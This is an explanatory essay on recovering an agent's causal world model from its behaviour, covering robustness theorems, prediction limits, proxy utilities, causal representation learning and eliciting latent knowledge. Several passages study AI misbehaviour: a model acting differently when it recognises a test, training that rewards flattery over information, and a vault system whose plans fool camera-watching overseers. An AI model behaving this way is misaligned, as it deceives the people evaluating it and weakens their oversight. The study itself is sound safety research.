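Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and watched its choices change. An observer can also leave an agent's beliefs alone, change its environment and see what it does. Two results from researchers at Google DeepMind show how much, and how little, this can reveal about the agent's causal model. If an agent chooses well after every change in a large set, its choices determine an approximately accurate causal model of its environment. But an agent's choice after even a simple change can be impossible to predict when the observer has watched it in only one environment.

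### Finding the point where a decision switches

In the kitchen example, there is smoke on 10% of evenings. Suppose an agent hears the alarm and decides whether to send the diners outside. Sending them out is worth 3 if there is smoke and −1 if there isn't, and leaving them inside is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of smoke at s, sending them out has an expected value of 3s − (1 − s) = 4s − 1, so it sends them out when s is above 1/4.

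When the alarm sounds on an ordinary evening, the agent raises its estimate of the chance of smoke to 0.5 and sends the diners out. It does this whether its causal model has an arrow from smoke to alarm or from alarm to smoke, because both graphs fit the same records. Pressing the alarm's test button is the intervention do(alarm = on). When told that someone has pressed it, an agent with the arrow from smoke to alarm puts the chance of smoke at 0.1 and lets the diners stay, while an agent with the reversed arrow still puts it at 0.5 and sends them out.

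An observer can tell the direction of the agent's arrow from its response to the button, and can work out the probability it gives to smoke from its response to a mixture of interventions. Suppose someone presses the button every evening and also fills the kitchen with smoke on a share q of evenings, and the agent knows q. With the correct arrow, the chance of smoke is q + 0.1(1 − q), which reaches 1/4 at q = 1/6. An observer who sees the agent start sending the diners out at q = 1/6 can therefore solve for the 0.1. With the reversed arrow, someone would have to clear the air instead, and the agent would stop sending the diners out when this happened on half of the evenings, since 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4.

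Richens and Everitt prove their main theorem by assuming unlimited access to the agent's policies, trying different mixtures of local interventions, and finding the critical mixtures at which the best decision changes. Those mixtures determine the arrows and the probability tables. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition for why this extends to larger graphs. To keep utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to know how utility depends on its direct causes, then what affects those causes, and so on back through the graph.

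### The three theorems

Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions on the environment, and let π_σ be the agent's policy after intervention σ. The first theorem concerns an agent whose policy π_σ is optimal for every σ in Σ. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet two conditions described below, these policies determine the graph G and the joint distribution P over all ancestors of the utility. An ancestor is a variable with a directed path into the utility, possibly through the decision, as with the alarm.

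The second theorem allows for mistakes. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\qquad\text{for all }\sigma\in\Sigma$$

Its policies then determine an approximate model P′ whose tables satisfy

$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. In the kitchen, a regret of up to 0.1 lets the agent choose wrongly whenever the chance of smoke is between 0.225 and 0.275. It might therefore switch at any q from about 0.14 to 0.19, and the observer's estimate of the 0.1 could be off by about 0.03. With a regret of 0.01, the estimate would be off by about 0.003. Errors of this kind can hide weak causal relations, so the recovered graph may lack some arrows.

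The third theorem is the converse. An agent with the correct causal model can work out an optimal policy for every soft intervention. If the entries in the model's tables are off by at most a small ε, the agent can find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε. Learning an approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under local interventions.

Here, an agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policy contains the same information as the model. Any causal question that can be answered from the model can therefore also be answered from the policy. The theorems do not require the network to store anything resembling a graph, and finding where it stores the information means inspecting its internals.

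Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The treatment has some chance of curing certain diseases and some chance of causing side effects, and the doctor cannot experiment by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To make reliable decisions after every such change, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases, how the diseases affect one another, and which symptoms they cause. A medical AI system needs the same knowledge to do this, whatever its architecture.

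The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Suppose a classifier predicts a label Y from features X, and the true arrow runs from Y to X. A classifier that stays accurate under known shifts in both variables must have identified that arrow, but the joint distribution of X and Y does not determine its direction without further assumptions. Unlabelled examples from the new environment can help, because if someone changes the distribution of Y and the distribution of X also changes, the arrow must run from Y to X.

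### What the theorems assume

The agent knows which shift has occurred. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because coping with unknown shifts requires all the knowledge that coping with known shifts does. An agent that copes without being told the shift would also cope if it were told and ignored the information.

A stronger condition is that the decision must not affect any variable that affects the utility. The kitchen example meets this condition because sending the diners outside does not change whether there is smoke. Ordinary classification and regression also meet it, but most control and reinforcement learning tasks do not.

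The other formal condition is that no single policy is best for every distribution the environment could have. If evacuating had no downside, an agent could always evacuate without knowing anything about smoke. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, which have measure zero among the possible settings of the tables and the utility. For example, suppose the utility is D + Y, where D is the decision, and a variable X affects only the spread of Y. Changing X doesn't change any decision's average utility, so no policy reveals that X affects Y.

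The most demanding requirement is the range of shifts. Σ includes interventions on every variable in the environment, even those the agent cannot observe, and nobody has tested a deployed system on anything like that set. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts will reveal part of the causal model, but the theorems do not quantify how much.

### When decisions change the environment

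The condition that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment rules out a large share of real tasks. An autonomous car, for example, affects lane occupancy and the behaviour of other drivers, as *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) points out. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect the environment. They also give an algorithm that extracts this knowledge from the agent's optimal policies and can start from arrows in the causal graph that the observer already knows.

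An observer can also probe an agent by keeping the environment fixed and changing the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal, possibly with many steps, and try to achieve it. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the agent expects a door to open when it pulls a lever. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals: pull the lever n times and have the door open at most k times, or pull it n times and have the door open more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. As k rises, the agent eventually switches to the "at most k" goal, and the value of k at which it switches shows roughly how many openings it expects.

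Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the observer's estimate. If the agent achieves goals of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a door opens half the time, we can estimate that probability to within 0.1 from the behaviour of an agent that is half as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) on goals of 101 steps. Agents that pursue long goals with modest success must therefore predict well. The behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step reveals nothing about the probabilities. Rare events also matter less, so a competent agent may know little about them.

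This result assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, does not act at random, and has bounded failure on every goal in the set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes all three assumptions and requires low regret only on average. The method is to treat predictions as bets. An agent that bets on rain whenever it is more likely than not will make the same bet at 60% and at 90%, so a single bet shows only which side of one half the agent's probability lies on. If the observer instead offers a choice between betting on rain and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this with K evenly spaced lotteries, the choices reveal the probability itself. The mean squared error is at most

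$$2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}$$

where δ̄ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

The model that an observer recovers in this way predicts what follows each action, but it is less than a full causal graph. Nayebi notes that it does not in general determine how variables within the same state affect each other. If smoke and an alarm appear in the same time step, for instance, the model may not determine which causes the other. It also does not determine counterfactuals. If two treatments each cure half of the patients, an observer cannot tell from those rates alone whether they cure the same half. And an agent need not make distinctions that its tasks never test, such as between the coin and the end of the level in ordinary CoinRun.

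In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin and co-authors consider an agent that is not told about the shift and has to work out which environment it is in from its own history. For example, two versions of a game might look identical at a fork, with the coin up the ladder in one and down the tunnel in the other, and a sign near the start that shows which version it is. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must reach the fork with different memories. If the same action worked in both, the agent could forget the sign without doing worse. To reconstruct the environment's dynamics from the agent's memory, they also assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate values for a set of additional goals designed as probes.

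An agent that already has the causal model can use it to plan under distribution shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents the possible shifts as interventions, and the agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred. For tasks of limited length, the value function remains piecewise linear and convex in this belief, so standard planning methods that rely on this property still apply.

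### The same model serves any goal

The third theorem holds for every utility function whose inputs are variables in the causal model. An agent that protects the diners under every shift therefore has all the information it needs to endanger them. Richens and Everitt note that this generality could explain how training on a narrow objective produces broad competence. It also means that an accurate causal model is no evidence that the agent values the causes in the designer's intended graph.

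Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the difference between goals and beliefs with a drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Accurate beliefs matter too, since a drone with a friendly goal and a faulty map might set the pizza down on a highway. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, define the utility and the model of how states change as separate components. Their example is a robot that pushes blocks around a table. The predictions that help it push a red block into a goal region would be equally useful for keeping the block out.

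To recover the causal model from behaviour, an observer must therefore know the utility first. Richens, Abel and their co-authors describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model, and their own method infers the model from a policy and a goal. Each requires two of the three, but a designer who has just trained an agent can observe only its policy.

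An observer who gets the agent's utility wrong will infer the wrong causal model. Suppose the agent in the kitchen gains 4 from evacuating a smoky room, not the 3 the observer assumes. It then sends the diners out when the chance of smoke exceeds 1/5, and with the button pressed it switches at q = 1/9. The observer, still using the threshold of 1/4, wrongly concludes that the agent puts the ordinary chance of smoke at 0.16, when the agent's actual belief is accurate.

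A CoinRun agent that runs past a displaced coin poses the same problem. Better information about coins would correct its behaviour if its goal is to get the coin, but not if its goal is to reach the end of the level.

Low regret under the designer's utility is more reassuring, because the agent then acts well by the designer's standard after every intervention in the set, whatever its motives. But a tester can try only some of those interventions. An agent whose causal model is good enough to include the tester might also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when a line in the task mentioned a benchmark.

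Extracting a causal model from an agent is also useful for safety, because formal definitions of harm, deception and intention require one. Critics doubt that anyone can obtain such a model for realistic settings. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently robust agent must already have learned one, and that an observer can extract it. Their reply is strongest for agents far more robust than any that researchers have tested this way.

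### Two models that agree on all the training data

Most observers see an agent in at most a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict from this. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to some causal model, and that it is "grounded" in its training environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct. They assume nothing about its beliefs in other environments.

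Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and Z is a yes-or-no measure of blood pressure that also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. After training, the hospital considers using the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table gives the outcome for each type of patient under treatment A and then under treatment B, first in training and then according to two causal models of what happens under do(Z = 1):

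| Patient type | Z in training | Training: A, B | Model 1, do(Z = 1): A, B | Model 2, do(Z = 1): A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training data exactly, and a system with either one chooses B in training, so its behaviour there doesn't show which model it has. Under do(Z = 1), model 1 gives an expected utility of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so a system with that model continues to choose B. Model 2 gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so a system with that model switches to A.

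The training data on patients with Z = 1 aren't enough to tell which treatment is better when the drug sets Z to 1. Treatment A helped half of those patients and treatment B helped all of them, but they were all of types 1 and 4. The drug also raises Z to 1 for types 2, 3 and 5, who never had Z = 1 in training. Because the hidden patient type affects both blood pressure and outcome, observing Z = 1 differs from setting Z to 1, as with the dose of aspirin.

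### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable after a shift if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability could be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

To rule out A, the observer must show that B has the higher expected utility in every causal model that fits the data. The agent's preference gap for B over A is

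$$\Delta_{B>A}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[Y\mid do(Z=1),B]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[Y\mid do(Z=1),A]$$

where M̂ is the agent's causal model. Its smallest possible value is

$$\min\Delta_{B>A}=P_B(Z=1,Y=1)+P_A(Z=1,Y=0)-1=0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$$

in which the subscripts show the treatment given in training. The number is easy to check by hand. The 40% of patients who already had Z = 1 contribute 0.4 to the average for B and 0.2 to the average for A, a lead of 0.2 for B. The remaining 60% could all do well with A and badly with B, which would take 0.6 off that lead. They could equally well do the opposite, so the gap lies anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

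Conversely, A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.8. Since neither minimum is above zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment, and the system is not even weakly predictable. The data still narrow the range a little, because without them both minimums would be −1.

The same arithmetic shows when prediction would succeed. Suppose that 90% of patients had Z = 1 in training and that B's lead among them contributed 0.3 to the overall average. The other 10% could reduce this by at most 0.1, so B would stay ahead by at least 0.2 and the observer could rule out A. In general, it is safer to predict the effect of making a common condition universal than of making a rare one universal.

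In the coin game, if 1% of training levels have a displaced coin, do(L = 0) raises that share to 100%. Fetching the coin beats running to the end in the original 1%, but the other 99% are unconstrained, so the minimum gap is 0.01 − 0.99, or −0.98. The bound therefore allows even an agent that fetched every displaced coin in training to believe that running to the end is better in levels where someone has moved the coin.

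That belief would be odd if the level generator placed the coins at random, because the coin's position and the reward would then have no hidden common cause. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions of this kind tighten the bounds. In the coin game, assuming that the agent's causal model has no hidden common cause would close the gap, because setting L to 0 would then have the same effect as finding it at 0. A designer's causal graph can supply such assumptions, but only if the arrows missing from the graph are also missing from the agent's model.

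### More environments and vaguer shifts

Data from additional environments help in a similar way, provided that the agent is grounded in them too. Suppose the new drug fixes two variables at 1, and only 40% of the original patients had both at 1, so the outcomes of the other 60% are unknown. If the observer also has data from a trial that fixed the first variable at 1, and the second was already 1 for 90% of the patients in it, the unknown share falls to 10%. Bellot and colleagues prove that the best bound combines the environments, and may use one for the lower limit on B and another for the upper limit on A. As the observer adds experiments, the range of models that fit the agent's behaviour narrows, and the observer gets closer to the situation in Richens and Everitt's theorems.

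Telling the agent that something has changed, without saying what, has the opposite effect. If a hospital tells the system that blood pressure behaves differently in its patients but can't say how, the system could assume a change that favours either treatment. Bellot et al. prove that the minimum gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, so no amount of data from the old environment can rule out any decision.

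Partial information about the new patients restores some of the constraint. If the system learns that 90% of them have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training, the lower bounds become −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B. The system can't exclude either treatment on these figures, though this bound is not the tightest possible.

The bounds also widen when the agent's beliefs about training are only approximately correct. If its probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the two minimums fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the observer can exclude something only if the gap exceeds that threshold.

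Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. One example is the counterfactual belief that changing a patient's race or gender would have changed the outcome. Suppose treatment succeeds for 40% of one group. The agent might believe that belonging to the other group would have lowered this success rate by up to 40 percentage points or raised it by up to 60. This range always spans 100 points and includes zero, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

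### An agent with a proxy utility

All of these bounds take the recorded outcome Y as the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has internalised its own notion of health, Y*, which usually agrees with Y in training. If nothing connects the two, behaviour in training puts no limit on the preference gap. Suppose, however, that whenever Y is 1, Y* is also 1 with a probability of at least α. Then

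$$\Delta_{B>A}\ge\alpha\,P_B(Z=1,Y=1)-1,\qquad \Delta_{A>B}\ge\alpha\,P_A(Z=1,Y=1)-1$$

With α = 0.9, the bounds are 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. With α = 0, both are −1. The observer does not need to know the relationship between Y and Y* under the new drug, because the bounds hold for any such relationship.

This is the formal counterpart of a proxy goal, and it shows why agreement in training is weak protection. Even with perfect agreement whenever the patient does well (α = 1), the first bound is −0.6, compared with −0.4 when the observer knows the utility exactly. The condition covers only successes, so the agent may also count some failures as successes, just as a CoinRun agent that values reaching the end would count a run that missed the coin as a success.

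### Giving a language model the true graph

An observer who cannot recover an agent's causal model might give the agent one instead. Song and Cai tested this with language-model agents in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper for May 2027. Such agents often have to coordinate connected services, such as a shop's payment and delivery, where a change in one affects the others.

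A model trained on past records can predict these effects badly. Suppose staff mark an order as paid only after checking that the item is in stock. In the records, delivery reliably follows payment, but an agent that marks an order as paid without checking will not put the item in stock. According to Kori and Russo, a prediction of what follows an action counts as a prediction of the action's effect if the actions in the data were random, or if the recorded state includes every common cause of action and outcome.

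Song and Cai simulated a system with a hidden common cause and raised that cause's influence from zero to its maximum. The squared error of a model trained on recorded sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04. More data of the same kind would not have reduced the first model's error, because the recorded sequences do not contain the effect of acting.

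Their own method, Causal Compose, looks for arrows between services by checking whether an action in one is repeatedly followed by a response in another. It then uses the resulting graph to predict the effects of a proposed action, and can block the action if something it depends on is missing. If each of N trials carries out the relevant action with probability q and detects the response with probability r, the chance of missing any of the true arrows is at most

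$$|E^*|\,e^{-Nqr}$$

where |E*| is the number of true arrows. With ten arrows, q = 0.5, r = 0.8 and 20 trials, this is about 0.3%. The guarantee does not cover false arrows, which matters because the rule in the theorem accepts an arrow after a single successful trial.

Song and Cai then compared agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

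| What the agent had | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model based on recorded sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal structure | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true structure helped a lot in the shop. In ALFWorld it improved on having no world model by less than one percentage point, and with the airline it did worse than the sequence-based model. Causal Compose came first each time, but it also checks and revises the agent's actions, so its lead does not mean that a discovered graph is better than the true one. Song and Cai advise reading most of these results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

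A smaller experiment on τ-bench suggests what was missing. Highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of the agent with the true structure from 45% to 75% without changing its graph, and raised that of an agent with a discovered graph from 45% to 60%. Richens and Everitt's third theorem guarantees that a good policy can be derived from an accurate causal model, but a language model with the graph in its prompt still has to derive that policy. If such an agent fails after a shift, a designer cannot conclude that its causal information was wrong.

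## Whether the agent's variables are the designer's variables

A language model with a causal graph in its prompt gets names such as "payment" and "delivery" along with the arrows. A CoinRun agent gets only pixels, and no pixel is marked as part of the coin. The node K means nothing to such an agent until some function of the pixels stands for "the agent touches the coin". Causal representation learning tries to find such functions. Its methods assume that a few hidden causal variables Z produce each observation X, such as an image or a text, through an unknown function g:

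$$X=g(Z)$$

They then try to recover both Z and the graph over it.

### Two sets of axes for one cloud of dots

Suppose each image shows a single dot. Its horizontal position Z1 and its vertical position Z2 are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$W_1=\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad W_2=\frac{Z_2-Z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

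W1 and W2 also have mean 0 and variance 1. They are jointly normal with zero covariance, so they are independent. A learner that describes each dot by W1 and W2 therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that uses Z1 and Z2. More images don't help, because the dots together form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

The two descriptions disagree about interventions. Setting Z1 to 2 moves every dot to a vertical line and leaves its height alone. Setting W1 to 2 slides every dot diagonally until Z1 + Z2 is about 2.83. Suppose the designer's utility is Z1 − Z2:

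| | Average Z1 | Average Z2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(Z1 = 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| do(W1 = 2) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The instruction "Set the first variable to 2" is worth 2 in one description and 0 in the other. The agent with the rotated variables lacks only the translation between its variables and the designer's. It has lost no information, since Z1 − Z2 = −√2 W2.

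Redescribing variables can also change the graph. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes two particles whose positions, P1 and P2, are independent and do not affect each other, then redescribes them as C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. If the particles are at 2 and 3, C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving both particles, to 0 and 4. In another example, one variable causes a second, and the same redescription produces two variables that each affect the other. An ordinary causal Bayesian network cannot represent this because its graph must be acyclic.

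In the particle example, the original variables are preferable on physical grounds, because the particles are in different places and nobody could reliably change C alone. Spirtes points out that this argument seldom applies to psychology or economics. Inflation and gross domestic product don't occupy separate regions of space, and neither do the clarity and completeness of an answer.

### What interventions add

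Suppose a second set of images comes from an environment where someone has moved every dot three units to the right. This changes the distribution of only one of the designer's variables, Z1, but it changes both rotated variables, raising the average of W1 by 2.12 and lowering the average of W2 by the same amount. A learner that knows each new environment changes the mechanism of only one variable can therefore reject the rotated variables.

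von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove a general result of this kind. It holds for any number of variables and any smooth, invertible g. For every variable, the learner needs a pair of environments with two different perfect interventions, which cut the variable off from its parents and give it a new distribution. The learner must know which environments form a pair, but not which variable they change.

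The proof compares how common an image x is in the two environments of a pair. The mechanisms of all the other variables are the same in both, and so is g, so they cancel:

$$\frac{p_e(x)}{p_{e'}(x)}=\frac{\tilde p_i(v_i)}{\tilde p'_i(v_i)}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the variable V_i that the interventions changed. If it always rises or always falls as v_i grows, any representation that fits both environments must contain a coordinate that depends on V_i and nothing else. Ordinary data could not replace one of the interventions in this step, because the ratio would then also depend on the parents of V_i. (When there are only two variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, unless the mechanisms happen to be finely tuned to each other.)

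The recovered variables can still differ from the true ones in order and scale. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes this as

$$Z_j=\psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

where Z* are the true variables, π reorders them and each ψ_j is an invertible function. One of the learned variables might be the cube of the dot's height, for instance. A weaker kind of recovery finds only blocks of variables, such as the dot's position as a whole, separate from its colour.

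Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no amount of interventional data can remove the ambiguity in the variables' order and scale. The strength of each causal influence, measured independently of units, is the same in every solution. But do(V = 2) has no definite meaning until someone supplies a scale, and a designer still needs labels to identify which variable is the height. A few labels are probably enough, since the learner has already separated the variables.

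The theorem also assumes that faithfulness holds, that the number of variables is known, and that each image determines all the variables that produced it. It doesn't help with the standard CoinRun training set, in which no environment separates touching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

### Weaker interventions

Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, show that the learner does not need to know which environments form a pair if it also has ordinary data. They also work out what can be learned from less informative data when g is linear. They use "hard intervention" to mean a perfect one, while a soft intervention may leave the parents some influence.

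| Data | Function g | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, no interventions | Any smooth, invertible function | Neither the variables nor the graph |
| One soft intervention per variable | Linear | Each variable mixed with its ancestors, and which variables are ancestors of which |
| The same, with sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms | Linear | Each variable mixed with some of its parents, and the whole graph |
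| One hard intervention per variable | Linear | Each variable up to order and scale, and the whole graph |
| Two hard interventions per variable, plus ordinary data | Any smooth, invertible function | Each variable up to order and scale, and the whole graph |

Even if the learner knows the graph and every intervention's target, the remaining ambiguity depends on which interventions are available, as *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes for linear g.

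Environments outside a laboratory seldom differ by one clean intervention. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow soft interventions that change several unknown variables at once. They prove that a learner can still recover the whole graph if each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise and the mechanisms vary enough between environments. However, a learned variable may be mixed with its "surrounding parents", the parents that are also parents of all its children.

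This mixing could matter in a game like CoinRun. Suppose its four variables were continuous and met the theorem's conditions, and that the agent looks at the coin before choosing a route. The coin's location (L) is then a parent of both reaching the end (E) and E's only child, touching the coin (K). The learned version of "reaches the end" could therefore depend partly on where the coin is. The learned version of K would be unmixed, because neither of K's parents has an arrow into the reward. By Ng and colleagues' count, this graph would need at least 24 environments. Their experiments used three simulated variables, and they leave real data to future work.

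### A test with known causes

In real data, the true variables are usually unknown, so researchers can't check whether a method has found them. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) avoids this problem with an optical experiment in which a camera photographs a coloured light through two rotating polarizers. The experimenters set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angle of each polarizer, so they know which five variables a method should recover.

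One method was trained on 60,000 photographs, including some taken under an intervention on each setting. The average correlation between its learned variables and the true ones was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, and its graphs differed greatly across five runs. On images from a noise-free simulator of the same apparatus, it scored 0.89. The method assumes that the settings completely determine the image, which isn't true of a real camera. Another method, which combines several views of the same scene, failed to separate the angles of the two polarizers, even though one view contained a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with one of the angles. None of the methods recovered the settings consistently, and most failed on the simulated data too.

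A simple network trained on labelled photographs recovered all five settings reliably. The images therefore contained the information, and labels were a much better way to extract it than the theory of interventions. If a designer can recognise each intended cause, labelling examples is probably the practical choice.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) offer a broader test in *CausalVerse*. It has about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from realistic simulations whose causal variables are known, including simulations of traffic and of robots handling objects. The researchers argue that evaluators previously had to choose between realistic data and precise measurement.

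### Setting a total without setting its parts

Labels help only if the label names something definite enough to intervene on. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the history of cholesterol research to show how a variable can fail this condition. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. The total has two parts, LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. In their invented figures, each part is either low or high, and the total is "medium" if exactly one of them is high:

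| How the total comes to be medium | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|
| Someone sets LDL high and HDL low | 0.80 |
| Someone sets LDL low and HDL high | 0.10 |
| Nobody intervenes, and the person's total happens to be medium | 0.61 |

The chance in the whole population is 0.48, so "set total cholesterol to medium" can be harmful or beneficial. The last row is an average, weighted by how common each combination of LDL and HDL is among people with a medium total. A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because researchers would use one drug, which changes LDL and HDL in its own way, and report the result as the effect of total cholesterol.

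The ambiguity doesn't matter if both ways of reaching a medium total lead to the same risk, as in an example from Spirtes and Scheines where the risk is 0.3 either way. A designer can test whether a node is fine enough by checking whether every way of changing it has the same effect on the utility. A node that passes may still be too coarse for other purposes. In their example, HDL also causes a different disease, so the total's effect on that disease would depend on how someone changed the total.

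### Setting "helpfulness"

"Helpfulness" in an intended graph for a chatbot is likely to be a total of this kind. Suppose a rater's helpfulness score is the sum of the information in an answer (I) and its flattery (F), while the benefit to the user is 2I − F. (The coefficients come from a version of the cholesterol example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025).) If information and flattery vary independently and by the same amount in the recorded answers, the average benefit rises by half a point for each point of helpfulness, so an arrow from helpfulness to utility looks correct.

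Adding a point of information raises the benefit by 2, and adding a point of flattery lowers it by 1, but both raise helpfulness by 1. Training on the helpfulness score will favour whichever is easier to add. If the designer knows the parts of helpfulness, they can fix the graph by replacing the helpfulness node with those parts and drawing a separate arrow from each.

A designer might keep the arrow by saying that adding flattery isn't "really" an intervention on helpfulness. Jørgensen and colleagues open their paper with a dialogue that shows how this kind of reasoning can protect a causal claim from counterevidence. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on B. On his first try, B doesn't take the value she asked for, so she has him try again. On the second, B has the right value but the result isn't what she predicted, and she tells him that he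 changed A as well. On the third, he gets the result she predicted, and she takes this as confirmation.

They prove that the trap is hard to avoid. Their theorem concerns rules for deciding which real actions count as which interventions in a causal Bayesian network, and considers four requirements that all sound reasonable:

- An action whose results match the network's prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
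- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under discussion.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Under any rule that meets all four conditions, an action that changes anything counts as an intervention exactly when its results match the prediction. Every network that fits the ordinary data then passes every experiment, so calling a network "causal" adds nothing. The designer therefore has to say, before seeing the results, which edits count as making an answer more helpful.

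Whether a graph is right can depend on the rule for choosing how to carry out an intervention. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, three squares lie on each side of the starting point. On the left, the nearest square gives a reward of −1 and the other two give +1. A graph with an arrow from side to reward predicts a two-thirds chance of +1 after do(side = left). This is correct for someone who picks a left square at random, but someone who takes the shortest route always gets −1. An agent that learns to minimise effort would always take the shortest route, however well the graph described the random walkers in its training data.

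### The human's network and the machine's

People can at least detect flattery if they look for it. In a 2021 report on what they called eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a harder case. An AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond and can predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and judge the outcome. They want the diamond to stay in the vault, but a thief could put a picture of it in front of a camera.

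"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two hypothetical Bayesian networks. The human's network is small, and one of its nodes represents whether a diamond is in a vault. The machine's network is much larger and better at predicting video of the vault, but it may have no node for the diamond. The designers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about the human's nodes from the state of the machine's network. They can train it only on cases in which people know, or think they know, the answer.

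At least two reporters would do well in that training. One translates between the networks and reports whether the diamond is there. The other reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The reporters agree whenever people are right. If tampering has fooled people in one training case out of a thousand, those labels are wrong, and the translator scores slightly lower than the simulator of human judgement. If tampering becomes common after training, perhaps because the system searches for plans that produce pleasing videos, the two reporters will often disagree, and the simulator, which training favoured, will be wrong when they do.

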